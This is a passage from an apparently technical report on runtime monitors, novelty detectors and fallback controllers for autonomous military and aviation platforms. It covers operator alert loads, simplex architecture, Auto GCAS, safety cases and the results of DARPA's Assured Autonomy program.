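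Patriot crews faced long quiet periods rather than nine alerts a minute. An Army general described their problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Reducing false alarms is therefore not enough, because an operator who almost never sees a flag may be unprepared to judge one.

The Defense Science Board recommended more operator oversight and control, with changes to software, displays and training. Hawley is less optimistic about oversight, because people are poor at watching an automated system for long periods and stepping in at the right moment. He reports that the Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications, but that similar incidents still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. This is a reason to include false alarms, missed vehicles and ambiguous cases in training on novelty flags, as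 well as operating procedures.

### Whether there is time to ask

A missile flying at 300 meters per second, first seen 10 kilometers away, reaches a ship in about 33 seconds. The operator gets only part of that time. In the time budget below, the ship must destroy the missile at least 2 kilometers away, and its interceptor averages 600 meters per second. These figures and the times for each step are assumptions, not data from a real system.

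| Step | 300 m/s, seen at 10 km | 300 m/s, seen at 20 km | 900 m/s, seen at 10 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the missile is 2 km away | 26.7 s | 60.0 s | 8.9 s |
| Detect, track and classify | −4.0 s | −4.0 s | −4.0 s |
| Display the track and the flag | −1.0 s | −1.0 s | −1.0 s |
| Launch the interceptor | −3.0 s | −3.0 s | −3.0 s |
| Interceptor flies 2 km | −3.3 s | −3.3 s | −3.3 s |
| Left for the operator | 15.3 s | 48.7 s | −2.4 s |

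In the first case, asking the operator is possible but leaves little margin. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave participants 25 seconds to choose an uncrewed vehicle for a mission under low time pressure and 12 seconds under high time pressure. The operator's 15 seconds is close to their high-pressure condition, and a mistake could kill people, unlike in the laboratory task. The Patriot crew had about a minute and still made the wrong decision. An operator who first spent 10 seconds finishing a check on another flag would have only 5 left.

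The 15-second figure also applies only to a single shot. If the ship must have time to fire a second interceptor after a miss, and assessing the first shot takes 3 seconds, the first interception has to happen about 4.8 kilometers away, 17.3 seconds after detection. Detection and display take 5 seconds, launch takes 3, and the flight takes 8. This leaves 1.3 seconds for the operator, so asking about a flag means giving up the second shot.

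The faster missile leaves no time to ask the operator. Hawley reaches a similar conclusion about ballistic missiles, where engagements are too complex and too fast for people to control each step. In such cases, the commander has to decide beforehand what the system will do if it flags a track. A longer-range sensor can give the operator time to decide. Detecting the slower missile at 20 kilometers instead of 10 adds 33 seconds, all of which the operator can use.

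### Ways to reduce the burden

One remedy is to group flags so the operator gets one alert per vehicle instead of one per frame. Suppose the 10,000 detections come from 500 vehicles, each seen 20 times. If all 20 views of a vehicle get the same result, grouping reduces 543 flags to about 27 alerts an hour. One in twelve alerts is still correct, but the operator has over two minutes for each.

Grouping flags by vehicle can backfire if false alarms occur independently from view to view. A familiar vehicle then has a 64% chance of at least one false flag in 20 views (1 − 0.95²⁰). Alerting the operator to every vehicle with at least one flag would produce about 320 alerts an hour, and fewer than one in a hundred would be correct. Engineers should therefore group flags using a rule that uses all the views of a vehicle, such as an average score.

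Ranking flags by score lets an overloaded operator check the most suspicious objects first. If the hypothetical detector from the first section scored 10,000 detections, 50 of them unfamiliar objects, about 20% of the flags with a score of 5 would be correct, compared with 3% of those with a score of 4. A display that shows both as the same red box hides this difference. Cockpit researchers have tested graded alerts, but *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* leaves open whether they help.

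Experiments on showing operators more information about an aid's advice have had mixed results. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, varied the amount of information in a simulated task of managing uncrewed vehicles. More information made decisions faster and lowered participants' reported workload, but it improved accuracy only when the system also recommended an action. A flag that highlights an unusual part of a vehicle may therefore work better with a suggestion, such as taking a second image from the left.

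Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) note in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that explanations usually improve how accurately people use automated advice but can also increase their bias toward accepting it. With a novelty flag, operators could accept more false alarms because the highlighted patch looks convincing.

A briefing before the mission can explain what triggers a detector's false alarms, such as snow or a steep viewing angle, without taking time from a 15-second decision. In the ship collision-avoidance experiments of *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants were better at judging when to follow an aid if they had learned beforehand which variables it considered. Adding a confidence measure to the aid's recommendations brought no further improvement.

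The display should also show when the operator doesn't need to act. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (2026) tested a visual alert for remote operators of automated vehicles. Operators without the alert intervened more often than those with it, although the researchers had expected them to miss moments when they needed to intervene. An operator who can't see whether a detector is working may similarly start checking everything.

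Another option is to send flags to an analyst, who passes only confirmed ones to the person controlling the weapon. This protects the shooter's attention, but the analyst still has to check every flag. At 20 seconds per flag, the original 543 flags would keep three analysts fully occupied. It also adds delay, which is usually acceptable on a reconnaissance mission but not on a ship under attack. The US military had this problem after the F-18 shootdown, when the Air Force required Patriot units to get its authorization for every engagement. No more missiles came, so the rule was never tested against them, but Hawley writes that there is often too little time to get authorization against ballistic missiles, and that the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight.

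Alerting the operator only to flagged detections that could change a decision may reduce the workload most. If 2% of detections could affect a decision in the next few minutes, and they are flagged at the same rate as the rest, the operator gets about 11 alerts an hour instead of 543. The platform can log the other flags for later review.

A filter that suppresses unimportant flags can't rely on the model's label, because the flag is a reason to doubt that label. If the system suppresses flags on trucks because trucks are not targets, it will also suppress the flag on a missile launcher that the model has labeled as a truck. Engineers have to consider what else the object could be and whether that would change the decision. A flagged truck driving away on a distant road may not be worth an alert, but one that has stopped within missile range of the operator's ship probably is.

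## Switching to a fallback mode: simplex and runtime assurance

A platform may have to switch to a safer behavior without asking an operator, for example when a fast missile leaves no time or a drone has lost its radio link. In runtime assurance, a monitor makes this switch by transferring control from an unverified component to a verified one.

### The simplex architecture

Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan introduced the simplex architecture, the original runtime assurance design, in the 1990s as a safe way to upgrade control software on a running system. Later work, such as *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), adapts it to autonomous machines. The design works as follows:

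1. An advanced controller steers the platform in normal conditions. It may contain a neural network, and nobody has proved that it is safe.
2. A safe controller stands ready to take over. It is simple enough for engineers to prove that it keeps the platform within its safety limits, provided that it takes over in time.
3. A monitor checks many times a second whether the safe controller needs to take over.
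4. A switch passes on the advanced controller's commands until the monitor reports a problem, then passes on the safe controller's commands instead.

*Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) treats the monitor and the switch as one "decision module". The module is meant to use the advanced controller as much as safety allows, because the safe controller usually performs worse.

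The safety proof covers only the monitor, the switch and the safe controller, so engineers can retrain the neural network without repeating the proof. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain this in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a US Air Force Research Laboratory tutorial, but add that engineers still need some confidence in the advanced controller.

Aviation has a standard for this design, ASTM F3269, which ASTM International revised in 2021. It covers how to "safely bound" the behavior of aircraft systems that contain complex functions. The complex function corresponds to the advanced controller, and the standard surrounds it with a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. Following the standard does not certify an aircraft, but it gives developers and regulators a common description of what developers have to show.

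### The last moment to switch

The safe controller can help only if it takes over early enough. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall yet, but braking can no longer stop it in time. The switch has to happen while the system is still in the recoverable set, the set of states from which the safe controller can keep it safe.

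Suppose an uncrewed ground vehicle drives toward a wall at speed v, and its safe controller brakes at a constant rate a. It needs v²/(2a) to stop. If a delay of τ seconds passes before the brakes act, the vehicle also covers vτ at its original speed. Its state is recoverable only if the distance d to the wall satisfies

d ≥ vτ + v²/(2a)

For a vehicle at 20 meters per second that can brake at 5 m/s², the limits are:

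| Delay | Distance covered during the delay | Braking distance | Latest point to trigger the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | 40 m | 40 m from the wall |
| 0.5 s | 10 m | 40 m | 50 m |
| 1 s | 20 m | 40 m | 60 m |
| 1 s, while accelerating at 3 m/s² | 21.5 m | 52.9 m | 74.4 m |

A one-second delay is realistic because it includes the detector's reaction time, and Cai and Koutsoukos's detector for emergency braking took about 0.6 to 1 second to react. The last row accounts for the advanced controller still driving during the delay. Since nobody has verified that controller, a proof has to cover the worst thing it can do, which here is to speed up.

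The sensor's range sets a further limit. If the vehicle can recognize the wall from only 50 meters away and the detector has a 1-second delay, the vehicle cannot stop in time from 20 meters per second, even if its speed stays constant during the delay. It would have to drive at 17.9 meters per second or less.

An aircraft's recoverable set is too complicated for a formula like this. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, simulate the backup maneuver on board instead. From the current state x, their system predicts the path over the next T seconds and computes

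h_I(x) = the smaller of h_b(x_T) and the lowest value of h(x_θ) for θ from 0 to T

Here x_θ is the predicted state after θ seconds, and h is the margin to the nearest safety limit. The second function, h_b, is zero or more only in states that the backup controller can keep safe indefinitely, such as level flight. The aircraft is in a recoverable state if h_I is zero or more. In the braking example without delay, a vehicle simulated from 45 meters would stop 5 meters short of the wall, while one simulated from 35 meters would hit it.

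Their system, Guardrails, gradually replaces the pilot's command with the backup maneuver as the aircraft approaches the edge of the recoverable set. In 14 test scenarios over five flights of a modified F-16, Guardrails enforced limits on g-forces, altitude and position, even when the pilot tried to break them. These flights are good evidence for the safety system, but a human pilot took the place of the advanced controller, so they did not test the system with a neural network flying the aircraft.

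### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Since 2014, US fighters have carried a system related to these designs, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which supervises a human pilot and takes over if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that flying into terrain causes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path from navigation data, the aircraft's performance and a stored terrain map. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system acts at the last instant, rolling the wings level and pulling up at 5 g, and the pilot can override it. In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues recount that his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less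 than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The official counts of aircraft and pilots saved differ slightly. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin gives 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli business gave the higher figures as a minimum in December 2026, when she announced that Israeli F-16s would get the system. But The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) already gave 12 F-16s, so the count may be out of date.

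For the F-22, the Air Force Safety Center counts three more saves and Lockheed Martin counts one. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes the disputed cases. In one, the software only sounded an alert and the pilot recovered the aircraft. Counting a save requires a judgment about what would have happened otherwise. Even the lowest count is a record from real flights that no novelty detector in the earlier sections can match. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will also begin installing the system.

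Auto GCAS monitors the aircraft's trajectory, not whether its inputs are novel. An F-16 could therefore fly over a valley full of unknown missile launchers without triggering it. But the system can respond to a dangerous dive even if its designers never considered the cause.

Air Combat Command, which oversees Air Force fighter units, requires the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. Engineers can design for this because the distance to the ground is measurable and there is a last moment at which a pull-up still works. An unfamiliar image has no equivalent moment, so engineers have no comparable way to delay a novelty detector's activation until it is needed.

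### An unfamiliar input or a predicted breach

A runtime monitor can switch to the fallback when an input is unfamiliar or when it predicts that the platform will break a safety limit. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) argue for the second trigger in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*. Their first experiment used a standard control problem in which a small neural network balances a pole on a moving cart. They changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass, which produced movements unlike those in training. The network often kept the pole upright anyway. It coped well with changes in mass but tended to do worse as gravity increased. A novelty detector that stopped the cart after every unfamiliar movement would often have stopped it unnecessarily.

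Their alternative predicts the platform's path over the next five time steps and computes the smallest margin to the safety limit along it. For collision avoidance, this margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the required clearance. The monitor compares the margin with an allowance for prediction error and raises an alarm if the margin is smaller. It keeps adjusting the allowance according to how often recent predictions overestimated the margin. It also saves its worst predictions, which engineers use to train additional predictors for the new conditions.

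Lin and colleagues tested the monitor on two simulated cars under unfamiliar conditions:

| Test | Retrained on the new conditions? | Violations predicted | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small car, 5 of 21 laser beams missing | No | 56% | 92% |
| | Yes | 94% | 76% |
| Small car, heavy sensor noise | No | 96% | 61% |
| | Yes | 98% | 79% |
| Race car, five other vehicles | No | 97% | 54% |
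| | Yes | 98% | 59% |

The retrained monitor gave nearly the full five steps of warning in all three tests. But before retraining, it would have missed 44% of violations when it first encountered missing laser beams. A platform that meets a new condition in combat also relies on a monitor that hasn't been retrained for that condition.

The monitor's guarantee holds under any change of conditions, but only as an average over time. With the published settings, the allowance is large enough in at least a fraction 0.9 − 21/T of the first T steps. That is 79.5% after 200 steps, the longest run for the small car. It guarantees nothing for the first 23 steps. Failures can also cluster where they do most harm, and in the tests success rates dropped suddenly in difficult places such as sharp corners.

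A larger problem for military use is that Lin and colleagues assume the monitor knows the map, the platform's state and the obstacles without error. This separates safety monitoring from perception, which is reasonable for their purpose, but it excludes the failures that novelty detection is meant to catch. For example, if a vision model does not recognize a wire across a track as an obstacle, the wire will be missing from the predicted path too, and the margin will look safe. They also compared their monitor only with other ways of predicting violations, so the tests do not show how a novelty detector would have done on the same cars.

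Hodge and colleagues agree that an unfamiliar input is not necessarily unsafe. They describe a ground robot trained only in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling may make its network uncertain, although ceiling color has nothing to do with avoiding collisions. They would prefer a detector that ignores such features. But they also point out that engineers have demonstrated safety only for the intended operating conditions, so nobody can guarantee that a situation outside them is harmless.

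### Using both triggers

The two triggers fail in different ways, which is a good reason to use both. A predicted breach needs an immediate response, whether or not the scene is familiar. An unfamiliar input with no predicted breach can have a milder one:

| | No breach predicted | Breach predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | Continue | Switch to the safe controller |
| Unfamiliar input | Slow down, widen the margins or take another look | Switch to the safe controller |

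In the braking example, a flag might mean that the vehicle has reached a surface it has never driven on. The safe controller's proof is based on braking at 5 m/s², but on a slippery surface the vehicle might brake at only 2.5 m/s². The braking distance would then be 80 meters, and with a 1-second delay the latest switching point would move from 60 to 100 meters from the wall. The platform could use the larger distance whenever the novelty detector raises a flag. A false alarm would then slow the vehicle somewhat, whereas a full stop after each one might make the vehicle useless. If the vehicle cannot recognize the wall from 100 meters away, it also has to slow down.

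This arrangement still depends on the novelty detector flagging the new surface. If it doesn't, and the trajectory monitor's calculations are based on normal braking, neither will signal a problem until the brakes fail to slow the vehicle enough.

### Switching back

The platform also needs a rule for returning control to the advanced controller. Suppose the vehicle starts braking 60 meters from the wall, the limit for a 1-second delay. A tenth of a second later, it is 58.0 meters away and moving at 19.5 meters per second. It now needs only 57.5 meters, so the state is recoverable again. A monitor with a single boundary would hand control back, the advanced controller might accelerate, and the brakes would come on again moments later.

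Rapid switching like this wears out equipment and can confuse an operator. It can also be dangerous, because alternating between two controllers can destabilize a system that either one could control alone. To prevent this, engineers usually make the condition for switching back stricter than the condition for switching away. If the vehicle has to regain a margin of 10 meters first, it will brake for two seconds and slow to 10 meters per second before the advanced controller takes over. Engineers can also set a minimum time in the fallback mode.

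For a novelty detector, the equivalent is a second, lower threshold. A drone might switch to its fallback mode when the average score over a second rises above 3, and switch back only after the score has stayed below 2 for ten seconds. But a low score isn't enough if a damaged sensor caused the first flag, because the fault may be intermittent. A person or a separate sensor test should then confirm the return.

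### Failures that the monitor and the model share

A monitor adds little protection if it fails at the same moments as the model. In a simulation of a taxiing aircraft, Torfah and colleagues checked a camera-based network with a monitor that did not use the camera. The monitor used the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position to predict whether the network would steer badly. From 500 simulated runs, it learned to raise alerts mainly on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's shadow caused the network to make errors.

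The aircraft still strayed from the centerline where long skid marks covered it, because the monitor had no information about skid marks. A second version with this information switched to the backup controller in time, then switched back once the aircraft had passed the skid marks. Keeping the monitor's inputs separate from the model's protects against a faulty camera, but on a real runway the camera might be the only source of information about skid marks.

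Hodge and colleagues similarly divide detectors into filters and wrappers. A filter is part of the model, so its performance depends closely on the model's. A wrapper is a second algorithm around the model and gives more independent results, but it still shares the model's camera and often its processor and power supply. The safe controller can also fail for the same reason as the advanced one. If jamming disrupts satellite navigation, both the advanced controller and a fallback that flies the drone home may lose their position.

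Suppose that once every 100 flight hours, a drone's model makes an error that would destroy the drone, and that a detector caught 75% of such errors in testing. At that rate, the drone should be lost once every 400 hours. But if half of the errors in the field come from mud on the lens, and the mud also prevents the detector from catching those errors, the detector catches only 37.5% of all errors and the drone is lost once every 160 hours.

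### What a safety case can credit

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by documented evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Hodge and colleagues explain that developers work out how each learned component could contribute to a hazard and base its requirements on that analysis. They criticize researchers who treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety. A component that works 99% of the time can still cause serious hazards in the other 1%, so they recommend redundant monitoring.

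A safety case can still include an imperfect detector, but only for the risk reduction that the evidence supports. In the drone example, it should claim one loss in 160 hours, which includes shared failures, instead of one in 400. If the requirement is one loss in 10,000 hours, other safeguards have to stop 98.4% of the remaining errors. A trajectory monitor might stop some of them, but the safety case would need evidence that mud on the lens does not disable it too.

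Commercial aviation has a far stricter standard, which Hobbs and colleagues cite as one failure in a billion flight hours for the most serious cases. None of the detection rates in the earlier sections comes close to showing that a system meets this standard, so the main argument for safe flight has to rest on the verified controller and on limits for quantities that instruments can measure.

The safety case must also include the harm the fallback does. Suppose each switch to the fallback has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the drone. Ten false alarms an hour would then destroy one drone every 100 hours, as many as the model's errors would with no detector. The safety case therefore needs a false alarm rate from realistic conditions as well as a detection rate. It also needs the longest time the detector can take to run, because that time is part of the delay τ in the braking formula. Hodge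 and colleagues found this figure in very few papers.

Hodge and colleagues want the system to log any in-service violation of its requirements, because one may invalidate the safety case. If the drone's operators find more mud-related misses than the developers assumed, the developers have to reduce the credit.

### When no verified classifier can take over

All these designs need something safe to switch to. Engineers can build this for flight, because instruments can measure altitude and a simple controller can keep the aircraft above a minimum. But a learned classifier that labels an image "tank" has no verified classifier to fall back on. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* notes that methods for verifying neural networks can often give only weak guarantees. A simpler classifier would probably make more mistakes on the difficult images.

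Runtime assurance research has mostly focused on protecting the platform itself, as *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes. Its framework also checks whether a command leaves the vehicle able to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. A computer can check these conditions against a map and a fuel gauge. Work on perception has a similar limit. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) cites a design called perception simplex, which aims for verifiable collision avoidance when obstacle detection fails. Collision avoidance depends on locating an object, so verifying it would not show that the system can identify the object, which a decision to attack requires.

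The fallback for targeting therefore must not depend on the doubtful label. The main choices are to hold fire, loiter, return, use another sensor or ask a person, and each can be dangerous.

Holding fire is the natural default for a drone looking for targets, because a missed opportunity is usually less harmful than an attack on the wrong vehicle. Holding fire is dangerous for a ship under missile attack, or for soldiers who depend on the platform to stop an enemy firing at them. It is also possible only before launch. A missile in flight has to turn away, destroy itself or continue, and turning away may bring it down on someone else. Weapons policy can add a legal duty to end the engagement.

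Loitering gains time to resolve the doubt, but it uses fuel and keeps the drone within range of air defenses. The idea of a recoverable set also applies to loitering. A drone with 60 minutes of fuel that is 35 minutes from base and needs a 10-minute reserve can loiter for 15 minutes. After that, returning is no longer a safe fallback. A headwind that adds 10 minutes to the flight home would reduce the loiter time to 5 minutes.

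Returning to base removes the drone from the target area, but it leaves the troops it was supporting without cover and may lead an enemy to the launch site. Friendly air defenses may also mistake a returning aircraft for a threat, as a Patriot battery did with a British Tornado in 2003. An armed drone that returns automatically after a flag also carries its weapons back over friendly forces before anyone has diagnosed the fault.

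Another sensor can help if it provides different evidence. An infrared camera might show a hot engine where an ordinary camera shows only camouflage netting. But switching on a radar can reveal the platform's position, and the second sensor's classifier may also be a neural network that was never trained on the vehicle. As in an ensemble, both networks may then make the same mistake, and their agreement would create false confidence.

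Asking an operator is the only option that brings in knowledge from outside the platform. It fails if the radio link is down or the answer comes too late, and the transmission can reveal a hidden platform's position. The operator may also have no better information than the model. If the image shows only a blurred shape at long range, an operator who has to answer in 15 seconds may accept the model's label.

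The best order of these choices changes during a mission. On the way to the target area, a drone loses little by holding fire and returning. Over the target, loitering to take a second image may be better, and once fuel runs low the drone has to leave whether or not anyone has identified the vehicle. Commanders can set this order before takeoff, but the platform has to keep checking which choices are still available. For example, it should check its link to the operator before it raises a flag, because it can't ask the operator if the link is down.

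## What DARPA's Assured Autonomy program built and tested

DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, ran the Assured Autonomy program, which put runtime monitors and fallbacks around neural networks on aircraft, ground vehicles and underwater vehicles. Vardhan's *DARPA Assured Autonomy* dates the program's announcement to August 2017. According to DARPA, an 18-month first phase had ended by January 2020. A second phase followed, and its engineers were still presenting results in 2023.

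The program was based on the view that trials alone cannot prove an autonomous vehicle safe. I-Connect007, a trade news site, reported at the launch that proving safety through physical trials could take millions of them over decades, and that simulation gives little confidence about rare disasters. DARPA wanted "continual assurance", in which the vehicle keeps checking the safety argument after its design is finished. For example, if engineers prove a vehicle safe by assuming that its camera locates a painted line to within a meter, an onboard monitor has to check that the camera stays that accurate.

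| Domain | Ran the tests | Built the technology | Test problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | Boeing | UC Berkeley, Collins Aerospace, SGT | Taxi along a centerline and avoid obstacles |
| Land | US Army Ground Vehicle Systems Center | HRL Laboratories | Follow a planned path around obstacles |
| Sea | Northrop Grumman | Vanderbilt University, University of Pennsylvania | Inspect seafloor infrastructure without a map |

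### Steering a taxiing aircraft by camera

The air teams worked with TaxiNet, the Boeing network that Sharma and colleagues also used to test SCOD. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a taxiing network with about 100 layers that takes images from a camera on the wing. The network estimates the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centerline (the cross-track error) and the angle between the aircraft's heading and the centerline. A conventional controller turns these estimates into steering commands. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline.

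Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, built a simplex-style safety system around the network. The system was required to keep the aircraft on the pavement and minimize unnecessary stops on the runway (Cofer, 2020, *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*). These requirements conflict because stopping at the first sign of doubt keeps the aircraft on the pavement but blocks the runway.

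Three monitors estimate the cross-track error without a neural network:

| Monitor | Method | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up GPS velocity readings over time | By preference |
| Computer vision | Finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection | GPS is unavailable or has the larger error |
| Inertial | Adds up acceleration readings over time | Neither of the others is available |

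A selector continually picks the monitor with the highest confidence. Inertial sensing comes last because its errors grow fastest. A sideways velocity error of 0.05 meters per second shifts the GPS estimate by 3 meters after a minute, while an acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² shifts the inertial estimate by 18 meters (½ × 0.01 × 60²). To limit this drift, the system resets the GPS position with the vision estimate and starts the inertial estimate from the better of the other two. Because of these resets, the monitors are not fully independent. If the vision monitor identifies a tire mark as the centerline, a reset could pass that error to the other two.

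A component called the contingency manager then orders normal speed, slow or halt. It uses both the aircraft's current position and the point where it would stop if it braked now. Suppose the aircraft must stop within 5 meters of the centerline, brakes at 2 m/s² and is pointing 10 degrees away from the line. At 10 meters per second it needs 25 meters to stop and drifts another 4.3 meters sideways, so the manager must order a halt by the time the aircraft is 0.7 meters off the line. At 5 meters per second the drift is only 1.1 meters, so the manager doesn't have to order a halt until the aircraft is 3.9 meters off.

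Slowing down therefore avoids some stops by giving the network time to correct itself. It also gives the monitors time to reduce the uncertainty in their estimates. If the position estimate could be wrong by 1 meter, the faster aircraft in this example would have to halt even on the centerline, while the slower one could continue until it was 2.9 meters away from it.

A fourth monitor, a novelty detector, checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training data. Its role is secondary. The system uses position estimates to decide when to intervene, and the novelty detector helps it decide when to return to normal after a slow or halt order. A false alarm from the detector would therefore prolong an interruption rather than start one, which suits the requirement to avoid unnecessary stops.

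For the demonstration, Collins deliberately used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and ran at 4 p.m., and another was trained only on afternoon images and ran at noon. The defect led to unsafe behavior without the monitors, but when they were in place the system intervened and kept the aircraft safe. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020) concludes that the architecture can maintain safety despite defects in the network.

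The demonstration supports that conclusion for one kind of severe defect, but Cofer's account does not give the number of runs or how often the aircraft left the pavement or stopped needlessly. A system that stopped at any sign of uncertainty could have produced the same safe result, so the second requirement remains largely untested. The set times of day suggest that these runs took place in Boeing's flight simulator.

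The first phase also included tests on a small real aircraft. The assurance software detected an obstacle during taxiing and found a route around it. The aircraft described earlier, which stopped when its camera feed was obscured, was also part of these tests. That example is the closest the program came to runtime novelty detection on a real aircraft, but DARPA published no detection or false alarm rates for it.

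### Collision avoidance in flight

In the second phase, the air teams moved on to avoiding other aircraft. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes a small network trained by trial and error in about a million simulated encounters. The network plans a 20-waypoint route in under 60 milliseconds. In more than 10,000 random simulated encounters, it avoided the other aircraft and returned to its original route 98% of the time. In most of the failures, the aircraft started so close together that a conflict was probably inevitable.

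The tests assumed one other aircraft that never reacts and whose position is known exactly. Osipychev and colleagues still considered the failure rate too high for the network to work alone and wrote that it needs an assurance monitor. They report a live demonstration in Washington state in 2021, using a Cessna 208, a single-engine turboprop.

Collins built such a monitor. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describes how it works:

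1. The network and a conventional backup planner each propose a route.
2. The monitor predicts the other aircraft's path.
3. It checks whether each proposed route keeps the required separation.
4. A selector chooses which route the aircraft will fly.

The flight demonstration used a test aircraft and a second aircraft that played the intruder. The scenarios included different encounter angles, a moving storm cell and a deliberately defective network. Cofer says in *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* that run-time assurance guaranteed that there was no unintended behavior in the demonstration. The guarantee is conditional because Collins had defined the goal as keeping aircraft apart under stated assumptions about traffic. An intruder that turned unexpectedly could invalidate the prediction of its path.

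The team also analyzed the network with Marabou, a tool that can check a property over a whole range of inputs instead of a sample. When the two aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 meters apart, the network always turned away. But Marabou also found a case in which the network did not turn away from an intruder approaching at the minimum distance. This is a good argument for a backup planner, since 98% success in random encounters did not guarantee sensible behavior in such a basic case.

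The flight monitor checks routes for safe separation but does not check whether an encounter resembles the training data. An unfamiliar encounter would trigger the backup only if the network's route also failed the separation check.

### Vanderbilt's novelty detectors

Vanderbilt University worked more directly on novelty detection, using conformal calibration and martingale tests. Cai and Koutsoukos tested two detectors, one based on an autoencoder and the other on a one-class model, a network trained only on familiar images to place them all close to a fixed point c. The one-class model's novelty score is the squared distance ‖φ(x) − c‖², where φ(x) is the network's output for image x. The designers have to restrict this network's structure, or it could learn to place every possible image at c.

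The researchers ran both detectors on the simulated emergency-braking system described earlier. They trained its perception network on 8,160 images and used another 2,040 for calibration. The network's estimates of the distance to a stopped vehicle were normally off by about half a meter. In one run with heavier rain, the error reached almost 11 meters and the car hit the vehicle ahead.

At settings that gave no false alarms, the shortest average reaction time was 0.92 seconds for the autoencoder and 0.66 seconds for the one-class model. At its starting speed of about 26 meters per second, the car would travel about 7 meters in the time between the two. The autoencoder was also easier to disturb. Its score rose during a familiar run when the car passed a speed-limit sign that the autoencoder could not reconstruct well.

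The false alarm result covers very little driving. The one familiar run that Cai and Koutsoukos describe in detail lasted 7 seconds. If the others were similar, all 108 total less than 13 minutes. There were no false alarms in that time, but the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one every four minutes, which would be too many for automatic braking on a public road.

The researchers also ended each simulation at the first alarm, so the tests do not show whether the car would have stopped in time. Stopping in time would require a fallback, such as a radar that measures the distance without the camera, and enough road left to brake.

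Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues report in *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* that the detectors take about as long to run as the networks they monitor. Adding a detector would therefore roughly double the computing needed for perception. Cai and Koutsoukos used a desktop computer with a graphics card, so the running time on a small drone's computer would have to be measured separately.

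Vanderbilt University lists several later versions. One examines the perception network's output together with its input, and finishes before the next image arrives. Another uses a single autoencoder whose code partly separates different features of a scene, so it can indicate which feature is unfamiliar. This could help a vehicle choose a response, such as slowing down for rain or switching cameras for glare. The researchers tested that version in a driving simulator and on real road photographs. Rahiminasab and Easwaran, two of its five authors, later worked on the smaller encoder tested on a Jetson Nano.

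Vanderbilt's monitor for Boeing's airport images had weaker results, possibly because its unknown class was people. A person may occupy a small part of an image, whereas heavy rain changes all of it.

### Following a pipeline underwater

For the sea problem, an underwater vehicle had to follow and inspect a pipeline. Vanderbilt's software trained a monitor along with the vehicle's perception network. Karsai and colleagues show the monitor running through periods when the vehicle loses sight of the pipe, but they do not give its detection or false alarm rates.

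*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) took a different approach, monitoring whether the assumptions behind a safety proof still hold. In its test, which ran in a detailed simulator, an underwater vehicle counted as safe if it would stay between 10 and 50 meters from a pipe for the next 30 seconds, which kept the pipe within range of its side-looking sonar. The difficult case was a sharp turn as the vehicle headed toward the pipe.

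DARPA reports that teams also integrated their technology into an underwater demonstration vehicle. The learned components greatly reduced the time and energy the vehicle needed for its test mission, partly by combining work that would normally take several missions. This performance gain doesn't show how often the monitors would catch a perception failure.

Vanderbilt's toolchain, ALC, may be as useful to a military developer as any single detector. It records which data, settings and network version produced each result, and links them to the claims in the safety case. If engineers retrain the network, these records should show which monitors need new thresholds.

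### Learning where a network fails

UC Berkeley's researchers ran TaxiNet, a neural network supplied by Boeing, in a simulator under many conditions and trained a monitor to predict when it would steer badly. A novelty detector, by contrast, has to infer trouble from an unfamiliar image. Boeing did not tell the researchers what images the network had been trained on, so their position was similar to that of a military buyer whose supplier keeps its data secret.

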